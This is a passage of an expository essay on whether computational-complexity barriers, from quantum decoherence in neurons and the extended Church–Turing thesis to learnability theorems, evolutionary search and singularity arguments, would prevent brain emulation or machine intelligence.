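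Such a machine would still need at least one quantum bit for each two-state particle, so simulating the brain's 10^26 atoms would take at least 10^26 quantum bits. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that the main obstacle to an emulation at the quantum level might be the limits that quantum mechanics sets on scanning, rather than computing. Measuring a quantum state generally disturbs it, so nobody could read out the complete quantum state of a particular brain. A machine intelligence that didn't have to copy a particular person could perhaps start from a typical state instead.

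### How long quantum states last in the brain

These costs matter only if thought depends on large entangled states that survive long enough to affect it. Decoherence makes this less likely. When a particle's surroundings carry away information about which state it is in, its possible states can no longer interfere with one another. The particle then behaves as if it were in one of them with a certain probability, so a program can imitate it with random numbers.

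Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how fast a neuron that is both firing and not firing would lose that quantum state. When a neuron fires, sodium ions flow in through its membrane. For a typical nerve fibre 10 centimetres long, he estimated that about a million ions would have to be on both sides of the membrane at once, some 10 nanometres apart. A single collision is enough to reveal which side an ion is on. One ion would keep its quantum state for about 10^-14 seconds, but a million would lose theirs a million times faster, because a collision with any of them is enough. He got about 10^-20 seconds for collisions with ions or water molecules, and 10^-19 seconds for the electrical pull of nearby ions.

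Tegmark also considered the microtubules in which Hameroff and the physicist Roger Penrose locate consciousness. He found that if an electrical disturbance travelling along a tube were in two places at once, at least 24 nanometres apart, the pull of the nearest ion would destroy this state in about 10^-13 seconds. The disturbance takes about 5 × 10^-7 seconds to cross a short tube, five million times longer, and thought, speech and movement take between a hundredth of a second and a second. Tegmark concluded that the brain's thinking is classical. He added that if thoughts correspond to patterns of neural firing, a better-protected quantum process elsewhere would not change this, because it would decohere as soon as it communicated with the neurons.

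Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, agreed that neurons are unlikely to be both firing and not firing at once, but objected that Tegmark had tested the wrong model of microtubules. In Penrose and Hameroff's theory, each protein in a microtubule is in two shapes at once, and the position of each atomic nucleus differs between the shapes by only about the width of a nucleus. This distance is about ten million times smaller than the 24 nanometres Tegmark used, and in his formula the decoherence time is inversely proportional to the distance. With this and other corrections, they calculated a decoherence time of 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds. They then argued that ordered water and a gel of protein filaments around the microtubules might shield them, extending this time to as long as 10^-2 to 10^-1 seconds.

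The longer times that Hagan and colleagues calculate are not well supported. They say that their recalculated time violates an assumption behind Tegmark's formula, so the formula can't be relied on for their model. They also say that the formula predicts longer-lasting quantum states at higher temperatures, the opposite of what physicists observe. These are fair criticisms of Tegmark, but they also weaken Hagan and colleagues' own estimate, which starts from his formula. The longest times also depend on shielding. *Quantum Models of Mind* argues that their reply is mistaken about the temperature conditions for decoherence.

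The disagreement would greatly affect how much computation a simulation needs. Hagan and colleagues give an example in which a billion tubulin proteins, spread over about a thousand neurons, share a quantum state for half a second. If each protein has two shapes, an exact simulation could need 2^(10^9) amplitudes, a number with about 300 million digits. But a long-lasting state is hard to simulate only if it is highly entangled. According to AI Impacts, some birds appear to sense the Earth's magnetic field using pairs of electrons whose quantum states last at least 100 microseconds. Simulating the magnetic states of two electrons takes only four amplitudes.

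Some theories of the quantum mind do not need long-lasting states. The physicist Henry Stapp answered Tegmark in a paper with the same title, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000). He wrote that his theory relies on strong decoherence and does not use the effects that quantum computers exploit. Refuting quantum computing in microtubules therefore doesn't refute every quantum theory of the mind. But a theory without large-scale entanglement gives the sceptic no clear reason to expect a cost of 2^n.

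Decoherence can keep the entanglement that matters within small groups of particles, although electrons in the brain's molecules still obey quantum mechanics. Suppose each group has 20 two-state particles. Describing the exact state of one group takes 2^20 amplitudes, or about a million, and describing twice as many groups takes twice as many amplitudes. The computation needed therefore grows exponentially with the size of a group but only in proportion to the size of the brain. Researchers may also be able to calculate a molecule's behavior once and reuse the result for every molecule of the same type.

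### The extended Church–Turing thesis

The physical Church–Turing thesis implies that brain emulation is possible in principle, but it doesn't limit the computing resources required. The extended Church–Turing thesis does limit them, because it holds that an ordinary computer with a source of random numbers can simulate any physical process using resources that grow at most polynomially with the size and duration of the process.

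If the extended thesis is true, the computation needed to simulate a brain cannot grow as 2^n. A brain that needed exponential computation to simulate would be a counterexample, because it would do something in seconds that no ordinary computer could do efficiently, even if it wasn't solving a useful problem. Yao's proposal about the three-body problem applies the thesis in the other direction. Chou explains that a mechanical model is in effect an algorithm, so limits on algorithms also limit what scientists can work out with the model.

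The thesis is a conjecture, and quantum computers are the strongest reason to doubt it. If factoring is hard for ordinary computers, then a large working quantum computer would be a physical process that ordinary computers cannot simulate in polynomial time. Many computer scientists therefore prefer a quantum version, in which a quantum computer can simulate any physical process in polynomial time. If that version is right, simulating a brain could still take an ordinary computer exponential time, but only if the brain did something that quantum computers can do efficiently and ordinary computers cannot. Nobody has shown that brains do this.

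Penrose argues, more radically, that human understanding involves something no computer can compute. If he is right, even the physical Church–Turing thesis is false, and no amount of computing could reproduce that part of the mind.

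## Whether finding an intelligent program is the exponential step

The previous sections mostly cover the computing needed to run a simulation. But the program must first be found, with the right wiring and constants, and finding it could take far more computing than running it.

### Running a program and finding one

The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to Aaronson, who had been discussing the Turing test, that an efficient program for passing it may exist but take exponential resources to find. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with either a person or a program and has to tell which it is. Another speculation is that any program able to pass needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. If Kalai is right, a computer could simulate a human brain efficiently, though perhaps not with a program that people could ever write.

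Many problems seem to have a similar gap between finding a solution and checking it. Anyone can quickly check a completed Sudoku, but solving a large one can take very long. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but almost all complexity theorists assume they do. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time method solves every case of an NP-hard problem.

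There are 2^L possible programs of L bits, so the time needed to test them all doubles with each added bit. A computer that tested 10^18 programs a second for a century could try about 3 × 10^27, enough to cover every program of 91 bits, about the length of eleven characters of text. A computer twice as fast could cover every program of 92 bits. The human genome, which guides how a brain develops, has about 6 × 10^9 bits. Any sensible search would use a better method than testing every program, so Kalai's suggestion depends on whether the better methods also take exponential time.

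A low estimate of the compute needed to simulate a brain doesn't show how hard it is to find an intelligent program. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, for example, assumes that someone has already found the software. Even a working emulation would not refute Kalai. Its builders would have copied a brain that evolution had already produced, so they would have shown only that one intelligent program can be copied and takes little compute to run. Finding such a program without a brain to copy might still be exponentially hard.

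Someone who only wants a thinking machine could accept this, because they need only one program. If Kalai is right, brain emulation becomes more attractive compared with other routes to machine intelligence, because it replaces the search for a program with measurements of a brain.

### A theorem about learning from behaviour

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved something close to Kalai's suggestion for programs that learn from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who records what people do in different situations and tries to train a program to behave similarly. They call this problem AI-by-Learning and define it as follows:

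- A situation s is a string of n bits, and a behaviour b is a string of m bits.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains the ones that people might show in situation s.
- The engineer can repeatedly draw pairs (s, b) from a distribution D.
- The program A that the engineer is looking for can have a length of at most K.

The engineer succeeds by finding, with a probability that isn't negligible, a program that does slightly better than chance:

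Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

If people might show 4 of 16 possible behaviours, a random guess is humanlike 25% of the time. The program's required margin over chance, ε(n), can be as small as 1/n^d for some constant d. With n = 1,000 and d = 2, that margin is one in a million.

The engineer's other conditions are also generous. The data have no errors or sampling bias, a suitable program exists, and the engineer can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Van Rooij and colleagues also allow every candidate program to run in polynomial time. Any remaining difficulty therefore lies in finding the program, as in Kalai's suggestion.

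Their proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. The input is again a source of pairs (x, y), but y is a single bit. Either some efficient program of at most k bits predicts y from x every time, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to tell which. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose some method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
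2. Give M the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour.
3. Test the program that M returns on new pairs. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does better than chance.

This procedure would take polynomial time and usually give the right answer, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So M cannot exist, assuming that no efficient method, even one that uses random numbers, solves every problem in NP.

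Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem. They argue that the time and data needed become astronomical as situations become more complex, so humanlike AI is extremely unlikely in the next few decades. They also argue that any system built sooner is a "decoy" that behaves wrongly in exponentially many situations. Building language, reasoning and perception separately would not help either, because an engineer who could efficiently build the parts and join them could efficiently build the whole.

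These conclusions go further than the formalised problem supports, even if the proof is sound. Dr. Ingenia sees only people's behaviour, whereas someone who emulates a brain also measures the mechanism that produces it. The theorem would therefore not rule out brain emulation.

### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the distribution D changes meaning during the proof. D is first a distribution of human situations and behaviours, but in the second step the pairs come from Perfect-vs-Chance, which allows any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on those pairs, so the contradiction does not follow.

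The proof works only if M can learn from every such distribution, as the paper's appendix requires. But this is much harder than learning to behave like a person. The theorem therefore means that no efficient method can learn every pattern that an efficient program can produce. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known this, at least roughly, since the 1980s.

To show that the proof must contain an error, he replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, although neural networks have done it well since 2012. It would even show that a program can't learn to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

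The objection also applies to the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem. Perfect data make the engineer's idealised problem easier than the real one, but requiring success on every distribution may make it much harder. Without knowing which effect is larger, we can't conclude that the real problem is at least as hard as the idealised one.

Guerzhoy argues that human behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players follow the rules of chess, and people rarely write random strings of letters. This is a reply to a possible repair of the proof, which treats behaviour as almost arbitrary because a person with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm. Learning an algorithm may become easier if the data include what people write down while they work through it. If the data leave this out, the problem may become unnatural. No program could learn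 to predict messages that someone had encrypted with a secret random key, but an intelligent machine doesn't need to.

A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable would also have to account for inductive bias, a learner's tendency to favour some patterns over others. No bias is best for every problem, but the right one can make a given problem much easier, as the design of convolutional neural networks does for images. The proof would therefore have to define "humanlike" mathematically and show that no usable bias makes the problem tractable.

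In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) repeats the objection and lists his earlier paper as published in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal in which the theorem appeared. He classifies the theorem as a claim about learnability, not about what a computer can run, and finds that a surprising number of sceptical arguments about language models reduce to this type. The objection seems to defeat the proof, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is easy to learn, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does.

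Children provide some evidence that suitable biases exist. They learn to behave like the people around them from a few years of experience, although they learn by acting as well as watching. If thinking is a form of computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant for the sake of argument, then a simulated newborn would be a learning method that works on human data. But someone would still have to copy the newborn's biases or find them by another search, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce them.

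### Evolution as a search

Whether evolution needs exponential time depends on whether it can keep partial successes. Suppose an organism needs all of its 100 switches to be on. If it gains nothing until every switch is on, a random search needs about 2^100, or 10^30, tries. If each switch that is on helps a little, a process that flips about one switch at a time and keeps any change that does no harm needs only about 1,250 tries. With 200 switches, the random search needs about 10^60 tries and the gradual process about 2,900.

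Aaronson uses the same distinction to answer creationists who compare evolution to a tornado assembling a Boeing 747 in a junkyard. The expected number of tornadoes needed grows exponentially with the number of parts, whereas simulated evolution often finds good solutions in a polynomial number of steps. The logician Kurt Gödel nevertheless doubted that physical laws could produce a human body within geological time. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant has since developed a theory of which traits can evolve in a polynomial number of generations, but Aaronson says it is far from determining whether four billion years is a reasonable time for a human brain to evolve.

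*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, 2012) estimates how much computing it would take to repeat what evolution did. It assumes that most of the computing would go to simulating nervous systems to see which animals do best. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied 10^19 insects by 10^5 neurons each, about as many as a fruit fly has, and added a factor of ten for other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons alive at any time. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 FLOP/s. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to run a billion times faster than real time, at 10^25 × 10^3 × 10^9 = 10^37 FLOP/s. Their estimates range from 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, depending on how detailed the neuron model is. They expected engineers to need less, because engineers could select directly for intelligence, which evolution did not do.

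Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated a lower total, about 10^41 FLOP. She assumed that the nervous systems of our ancestors and their contemporaries together performed about 10^25 FLOP/s for about 10^16 seconds. She used this as a deliberately high estimate for training an AI system that could transform the economy, and gave it 10% of the weight in her forecast. The estimate leaves out the possibly large amount of computation needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings.

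The largest AI training runs still use far less computation than this. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers rarely disclose such figures, but the available hardware limits how large a training run could be in 2026. The table assumes that the AI sites in Epoch AI's count run at their peak 16-bit speeds, which a real training run would not reach.

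| Computation | Total FLOP | Relative to Cotra's 10^41 |
|---|---|---|
| Training Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^14 times smaller |
| Two largest AI sites for 100 days, 2026 | 2 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^12 times smaller |
| All AI sites in the count for a year, 2026 | 5 × 10^29 | 2 × 10^11 times smaller |
| Evolution with simple neurons, from Shulman and Bostrom's figures | 3 × 10^44 | 3,000 times larger |
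| Evolution with Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, from the same figures | 4 × 10^47 | 4 million times larger |

If computing gets ten times cheaper every 5.8 years, a project with Grok 4's computing budget could buy 10^41 FLOP in about 83 years. If AI computing sales kept growing at their recent rate, the wait would be about 25 years, but spending can't keep rising that fast.

Energy is also a serious obstacle. At the H100's efficiency, 10^41 FLOP would use as much energy as the world, at its current rate, uses in more than 100 million years. At Landauer's limit, the same computation would use about eight years' worth.

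### Whether evolution was lucky

These estimates assume that repeating evolution once would be enough to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that our existence is weak evidence for this. Intelligent life might arise on almost every planet like Earth or on only one in 10^30. In a large enough universe, there would be observers in either case, and all of them would live on planets where intelligent life did arise.

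If evolution produces intelligence with probability p, a project would have to repeat evolution about 1/p times on average. With p = 10^-6, Cotra's figure rises to 10^47 FLOP, which adds 35 years to the wait at Epoch AI's rate. With p = 10^-30, the extra wait is 174 years, and the total of 10^71 FLOP would require far more energy than any plausible supply.

Shulman and Bostrom consider several ways to put a bound on how unlikely the evolution of intelligence was. One is to look at intelligent animals that are not our ancestors. Octopuses and crows solve problems well, and humans would exist even if these animals didn't, so a selection effect can't explain their abilities. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was probably a simple worm-like animal. Much of the evolution from such an animal to a clever one therefore seems not to need extraordinary luck. Earlier steps, such as the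 origin of life, might still be very unlikely, but an AI project wouldn't have to repeat them. The step from a crow's intelligence to a human's might also be unlikely, and we have only one example of it.

The timing of evolution is another clue. If intelligence requires several very unlikely steps before a planet becomes uninhabitable, then on the rare planets where all of them happen, they tend to be spread fairly evenly over the available time. Five such steps in five billion years would be about 800 million years apart on average. The first brains appeared less than 600 million years before humans, which leaves little time for several such steps in between.

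The answer also depends on a dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. On one view, our existence favours theories that imply many observers, including the theory that intelligence evolves easily. This would largely cancel the selection effect. On the main rival view, our existence gives no such support, so the case that intelligence evolves easily has to rest on the evidence from other animals and from timing. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the objection from selection effects can be removed or moderately weakened, depending on which view is right.

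Guerzhoy uses evolution to argue against sceptics who think that producing humanlike language is intractable. If physical processes on Earth produced people, and doing so is intractable unless P equals NP, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He thinks it is more reasonable to doubt that P and NP differ. However, selection effects make the unlikely event easier to accept than he suggests, because observers would find that it had happened on their planet however rare it was. Sceptics could also reply that a problem can be intractable in general even if the particular case that evolution solved was fairly easy.

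### Fitting a brain model to data

Brain emulation avoids an evolutionary search only if measurements supply the program. A scan can show which neurons connect, but the model also needs constants, such as the strength of each synapse and the number of ion channels in each stretch of membrane. Researchers have to estimate the constants they can't measure by adjusting them until the model's activity matches recordings.

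Searching for the constants' values can take much more computing than running the model, because each setting requires a new run. Trying every combination of ten values for each of p constants takes 10^p runs. With only 20 constants, that is 10^20 runs, or about three trillion years at one run per second. The computing needed for a blind search therefore grows exponentially with the number of constants, even if each run takes little computing.

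Better methods avoid trying every combination. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes new simulators that support automatic differentiation, which calculates how a small change in each constant would affect the model's error. Doing this for all the constants together takes only a few times the computation of one run. The program then adjusts all the constants slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. A million one-second runs of a human brain at level 5 would take about 10^28 FLOP, half of what the two largest AI sites could do in 100 days at peak speed. A computer that can run the model in real time would finish them in less than twelve days, or a month or two with differentiation.

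Nobody knows whether a million runs would be enough. The method can get stuck at a setting that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed in 1988 that finding the best setting is NP-hard in the worst case even for a network of three artificial neurons, yet programmers routinely train networks with billions of constants. A chaotic brain model is also harder to fit, because the effect of a slightly different constant grows exponentially during the run. Fitting the model to many short recordings reduces this problem, but each run then has to start from a known state, which requires recording most of the neurons.

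Very different constants can also fit the same recordings. Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a small circuit that controls stomach movements in crabs and lobsters (*Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, 2004). Hundreds of thousands of these versions produced rhythms like the real circuit's, even though their constants differed widely. Faster computers would only find more such versions, so researchers need further experiments on the real circuit to choose between them.

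The problem is worse for someone who has only behavioural evidence. In *How hard is cognitive science?* (2021), Patricia Rich, de Haan, Wareham and van Rooij modelled the task of inferring a mental process from the behaviour it produces, and found it intractable or even uncomputable in each version they considered. Ozkirli argues in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping* (2025) that complexity barriers may also limit attempts to match behaviour to brain measurements. An emulation partly avoids this difficulty, because its builders don't have to explain the circuits they copy.

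Connection maps make the search much smaller. A complete map would rule out all but about 10^15 of the 10^22 possible connections in a human brain, and its synapse counts would roughly indicate the strength of each remaining connection, as in Shiu and colleagues' fly model. Researchers can shrink the search further by assuming that neurons of the same type share constants. With 5,000 types and ten constants per type, they would have to find 50,000 numbers instead of 10^12.

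A map of connections is often not enough on its own. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) tested this with pairs of artificial networks. They trained one network to reproduce the activity of another, which stood in for the brain and had the same connections but different neuron properties. The shared connections often did little to determine how the trained network behaved overall. But when they also fitted it to recordings from a small subset of the other network's neurons, it could predict the activity of the rest.

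This is encouraging for human brains, where researchers can record only a tiny fraction of the neurons. But mapping a brain's connections destroys it, so researchers who want both kinds of data from one person have to record the activity first. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* predicts that single-cell recordings of large brains will remain limited for the foreseeable future, so researchers will need ways to infer how a neuron behaves from its shape and molecules. One promising method, expansion microscopy, physically enlarges the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can show both the synapses and labels for particular proteins. If such labels predict a neuron's constants accurately, researchers can use measurements in place of much of the fitting. If they don't, a detailed human brain model could be affordable to run long before anyone can find the right constants for it.

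## What a non-polynomial barrier would imply for machine intelligence

Nobody has shown that simulating a brain takes more than polynomial time, and most of the evidence suggests it doesn't. If someone proved that it does at the level of detail thinking depends on, ordinary computers would probably never run a brain emulation, but that wouldn't settle whether they could be intelligent.

### What the barrier would rule out

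If each added neuron doubled the computation, no plausible growth in conventional hardware would be enough to simulate a brain. However, a proof of a non-polynomial barrier would have to show that the computation rises steeply. If each neuron multiplied it by only 1.0000000001, 10^11 neurons would multiply it by about 22,000, which is feasible.

The barrier would also mean that brains do something no efficient program on an ordinary computer can do, contrary to the extended Church–Turing thesis. This might show up as an unusual ability, but Aaronson sees no reason to think that people can efficiently solve NP-complete problems, the hardest problems in NP. If they could, that would be excellent evidence that no efficient program can simulate them. An efficient method for any one of these problems would solve every problem in NP, including factoring large numbers, yet computers are better at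 factoring than people are.

The brain's advantage might instead lie in tasks such as painting or writing poetry, which are unlike the ones complexity theorists usually study. Aaronson points out that this would require that no efficient program could even recognise a great poem. If one could, writing a great poem would be a problem in NP.

People might solve certain cases of hard problems faster than any program because they notice overall patterns. For example, a person sees at once that 1,001 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only 1,000 holes. When Aaronson wrote in 2011, programs given this puzzle as a logical formula tried one arrangement after another, and mathematicians have proved that large classes of such methods need exponential time. But a program that counts the pigeons and the holes also gets the answer at once. The example therefore shows a weakness in particular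 methods, and a sceptic would still have to explain why no efficient program could notice such patterns.

### Machines the barrier would leave open

The brain would prove that some physical device can produce intelligence efficiently. The barrier would therefore be a reason to build different hardware, and the right hardware would depend on why brains are hard to simulate.

If the difficulty came from entangled quantum states, a quantum computer might avoid it. But quantum computers are not faster at everything, and most researchers doubt that they can solve NP-complete problems efficiently. If a brain somehow did something hard even for quantum computers, they would not remove the barrier.

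An analogue computer represents quantities physically, for example as voltages, and lets them change according to the equations the user wants to solve. It can be fast and use little energy. But if it consists of ordinary electronic components, a digital computer can simulate it in polynomial time, as chip designers routinely do with circuits. Such a machine couldn't get past a true non-polynomial barrier, because a digital computer could then do the same by simulating the machine. To get past the barrier, an analogue computer would have to use whatever physical process made the brain hard to simulate.

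Living neurons already use that process, so brain tissue grown in a laboratory would remain possible whatever the barrier was. The obstacles would be practical, such as supplying a large piece of tissue with oxygen and getting it to form useful connections. Growing it would also raise a moral problem, since tissue that can think might be able to suffer.

Anyone with enough hardware can copy a program, but each machine built from living tissue would have to grow and learn separately. A mind that depended on a large entangled state would also be hard to copy, because quantum mechanics forbids a general method for duplicating an unknown state.

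### From simulating a brain to matching one

Even if no efficient program can simulate a brain, an efficient program might still be intelligent. To rule this out, a sceptic has to show that any efficient intelligent program could be turned into an efficient brain simulation. Complexity theorists call this kind of argument a reduction. If it worked, a barrier to efficient brain simulation would also be a barrier to efficient machine intelligence.

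Brain simulation does not seem to reduce to the intelligent behaviour that programs already produce. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* compares the chess program Komodo with Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history. Komodo had an Elo rating of 3,358 in 2016, and Carlsen's peak was about 2,882. By the standard formula, Komodo would score about 94% against him. But a program can play better chess than Carlsen without being able to predict his moves, and even predicting them would not amount to simulating his neurons.

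The effect on AI therefore depends on what the barrier prevents:

| What no efficient ordinary program could do | Brain emulation on ordinary computers | AI that copies no brain |
|---|---|---|
| Track the brain's internal states | Infeasible | Unaffected |
| Behave just as a particular person might | Infeasible | Could match people's abilities, but could not fully imitate that person |
| Perform some task that people perform | Infeasible | Would fail at that task |

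A proof about the brain's physics would establish only that no efficient program can track the brain's internal states. It would leave open whether a program could produce intelligent behavior without tracking them. Similarly, nobody can calculate the exact quantum state of a folding protein, but AlphaFold usually predicts the final shape well.

### Trained systems as evidence

The AI systems of 2025 and 2026 are the best test of whether intelligence requires a brain simulation. Their developers repeatedly adjust the numbers in a large artificial neural network, first so that it predicts text and then so that it completes tasks. The design borrows loosely from biology, but no part of the network represents a particular neuron in a brain. The proof of van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, which would have put humanlike AI out of reach by this route too, does not seem to hold.

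Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4 was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. By the roadmap's figures, the same amount of computation would run a human brain simulation for:

- 16 years at level 4 (spiking neurons)
- 14 hours at level 5 (electrophysiology)
- 5 seconds at level 7 (proteins)
- 5 × 10^-17 seconds at level 10 (single molecules), a twentieth of one time step

If intelligence required a simulation at level 7 or deeper, this much computing would achieve almost nothing. But systems developed with broadly similar methods can do a lot of skilled work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a system completes half the time. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that METR's result for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. It also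 describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a system can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the scale fifteen months later.

These test results are strong evidence that a machine doesn't have to simulate a brain to do intellectual work. They don't show how much computing a brain simulation needs, because the systems tested don't emulate any particular brain. The results would be the same whether or not a non-polynomial barrier existed.

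The systems also learned from an enormous amount of writing produced by human brains, and their success doesn't show that anyone could have built them without it. METR's tasks and CORE-Bench have results that someone can check, but much of what people do is harder to score. A sceptic can still argue that brains do something these systems can't, but would have to name the task, and there are fewer plausible candidates than there were ten years ago.

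### A program that looks up every answer

Aaronson uses an imaginary program to show what kind of barrier could keep computers from passing the Turing test. People decide whether someone else is conscious after exchanging a limited amount of information, which he generously puts at no more than 10^20 bits. A lookup table could therefore list every possible conversation up to that length, along with a particular person's next reply. A program with this table would pass the test by looking up each reply. Because the table is finite, computability theory does not rule out such a program.

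The problem with a lookup table of conversations is its size. There are 2^n possible conversations of n bits, so each extra bit doubles the table. Aaronson cites an argument from cosmology that no observable process can involve more than about 10^122 bits. Even a table with 10^122 entries would cover conversations of only about 405 bits, or 50 characters of ordinary computer text. English carries only about one bit of information per character, so a table that left out nonsense could cover longer conversations, but still only a few sentences.

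Penrose replied that a computer could just as easily contain a list of false statements, and that one with the right answers would have them only by luck. Aaronson thinks this gives up on the test, because if we have to look inside the computer to decide whether it understands, its performance no longer matters. He thinks Penrose could have argued instead that every program able to pass needs exponential resources, so that nothing much better than a lookup table exists. That would make it impossible to simulate a human brain within the observable universe. Aaronson knows of no compelling evidence for this claim, and sees little hope of proving it when nobody can prove even that P and NP differ.

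Language models are evidence against the idea that machine intelligence needs exponential resources. They can hold conversations of thousands of words, yet each fits on a modest number of processors. In the standard design, total computation grows at most roughly with the square of the conversation's length. Someone who thinks exponential resources are necessary can ask for a longer or harder test than current models can pass. But people can only hold conversations of finite length, so the test can't keep getting longer. Aaronson therefore doubts that it makes sense to extend the Turing test to conversations of any length, and without that extension it is unclear what "exponential" means here.

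The table also comes up in the dispute over the philosopher John Searle's argument that a program might pass the test without understanding anything. Some of his critics reply that this is plausible for a lookup table but not for a program small enough to exist, which would need to represent concepts and reason about them. If they are right, the difference between polynomial and exponential size affects which programs have minds. Aaronson finds the reply very interesting but does not commit to it.

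### Walsh's argument from complexity

Other sceptics accept that machines could match people but argue that complexity would stop them from improving without limit. They doubt the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which machines begin runaway improvement of their own intelligence. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Walsh (2016) gives six arguments against it, including one from complexity. He points out that even exponential growth in computing power is too slow for methods whose computing needs grow faster than exponentially. No amount of computing power can solve an undecidable problem, which is one that no program can solve in every case.

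The work needed to search through every possible order of n items, for example, grows faster than exponentially. Going from 20 items to 21 takes 21 times as much work, so if computing gets ten times cheaper every 5.8 years, it would take about 7.7 years before the larger search could be done for the same price. Progress continues, but each additional item takes longer than the last, and going from 100 to 101 would take 11.6 years.

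Walsh concedes that many complexity results concern only the worst case. AI researchers often use heuristics, methods that tend to work well in practice but come with no guarantee. But he adds that heuristics also have fundamental limits, and that a superhuman intelligence could not solve some classes of problem well, even approximately.

The travelling salesman problem supports Walsh's rejoinder. If the distances between cities can be any positive numbers and P differs from NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a route even within a thousand times the length of the shortest. But this limit again concerns the worst case. On a real map, a detour through a third city is never shorter than the direct route, which makes good approximations much easier to find. Walsh is right that some problems have no effective heuristic, but he doesn't show that intelligence depends on solving them.

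The same limits apply to people. Gwern quotes Aaronson's remark that robots wouldn't need to solve every NP problem efficiently to defeat humanity, only to have better heuristics than the imperfect ones evolution gave us. Walsh, whose argument is about runaway improvement, might agree, since he expected in 2016 that AI would become superhuman within 30 or 40 years.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that a machine can be superintelligent without solving undecidable problems, which seems right. He also suggests, less convincingly, that quantum computers or some undiscovered kind of machine could avoid most limits from complexity. Quantum computers would be much faster on some problems, but they can compute only the same functions as ordinary computers, so undecidable problems would stay undecidable.

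### Naam's comparison with chemistry

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science-fiction writer and technologist Naam asks what would happen if designing intelligence were as hard as protein folding and other problems in chemistry. Those problems are still hard, even though computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since computational chemistry began in the 1950s. Even the fastest and least accurate approximations take time that grows as n^2, where n is the size of the problem.

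Suppose designing a mind of intelligence x takes work proportional to x^2, and a team builds an AI twice as intelligent as the team. In the same time, that AI can do twice as much work as the team did, so it can design a successor √2 times as intelligent as itself, a gain of about 40%. The successor can do only 1.41 times as much work as its designer, so the next gain is a factor of √1.41, or 19%. All later generations together improve on the original AI by a factor of

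2^(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...) = 2

So the AI's descendants never become more than twice as intelligent as it was. Naam concludes that runaway improvement is possible only if the difficulty of designing intelligence grows linearly or almost linearly. He cites Intel as a real example of a feedback loop that did not run away. Its engineers use vast numbers of processors to design better ones, yet the time between doublings has stayed roughly constant.

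The limit in this model depends heavily on the exponent. If the work grows as x^p, with p greater than 1, the total improvement is 2^(1/(p−1)). For p = 3 that is a factor of 1.41, but for p = 1.1 it is 1,024. Nobody knows the right value of p, or even how to measure intelligence on such a scale. Walsh similarly notes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear when measured on a logarithmic scale.

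The limit also depends on giving each generation the same time and hardware. If the work grows as the square of intelligence, ten times as much computing gives √10, or about 3.2, times as much intelligence. If computing grew exponentially, intelligence would too, at half the rate. Gwern makes a similar objection, that an AI facing steeper computing requirements could acquire more computers.

Diminishing returns don't always lead to a limit. Yampolskiy's example is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., whose terms keep shrinking although the total eventually passes any number. But the total grows very slowly, and it takes about 272 million terms to pass 20.

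Hertling (2014) compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several poorly known quantities, in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, an early reply to Naam. Naam fully believes that people can build digital minds and even upload human ones. Like Walsh, he argues against runaway improvement, so his argument does not support the view that machine intelligence is impossible.

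### Gwern's replies

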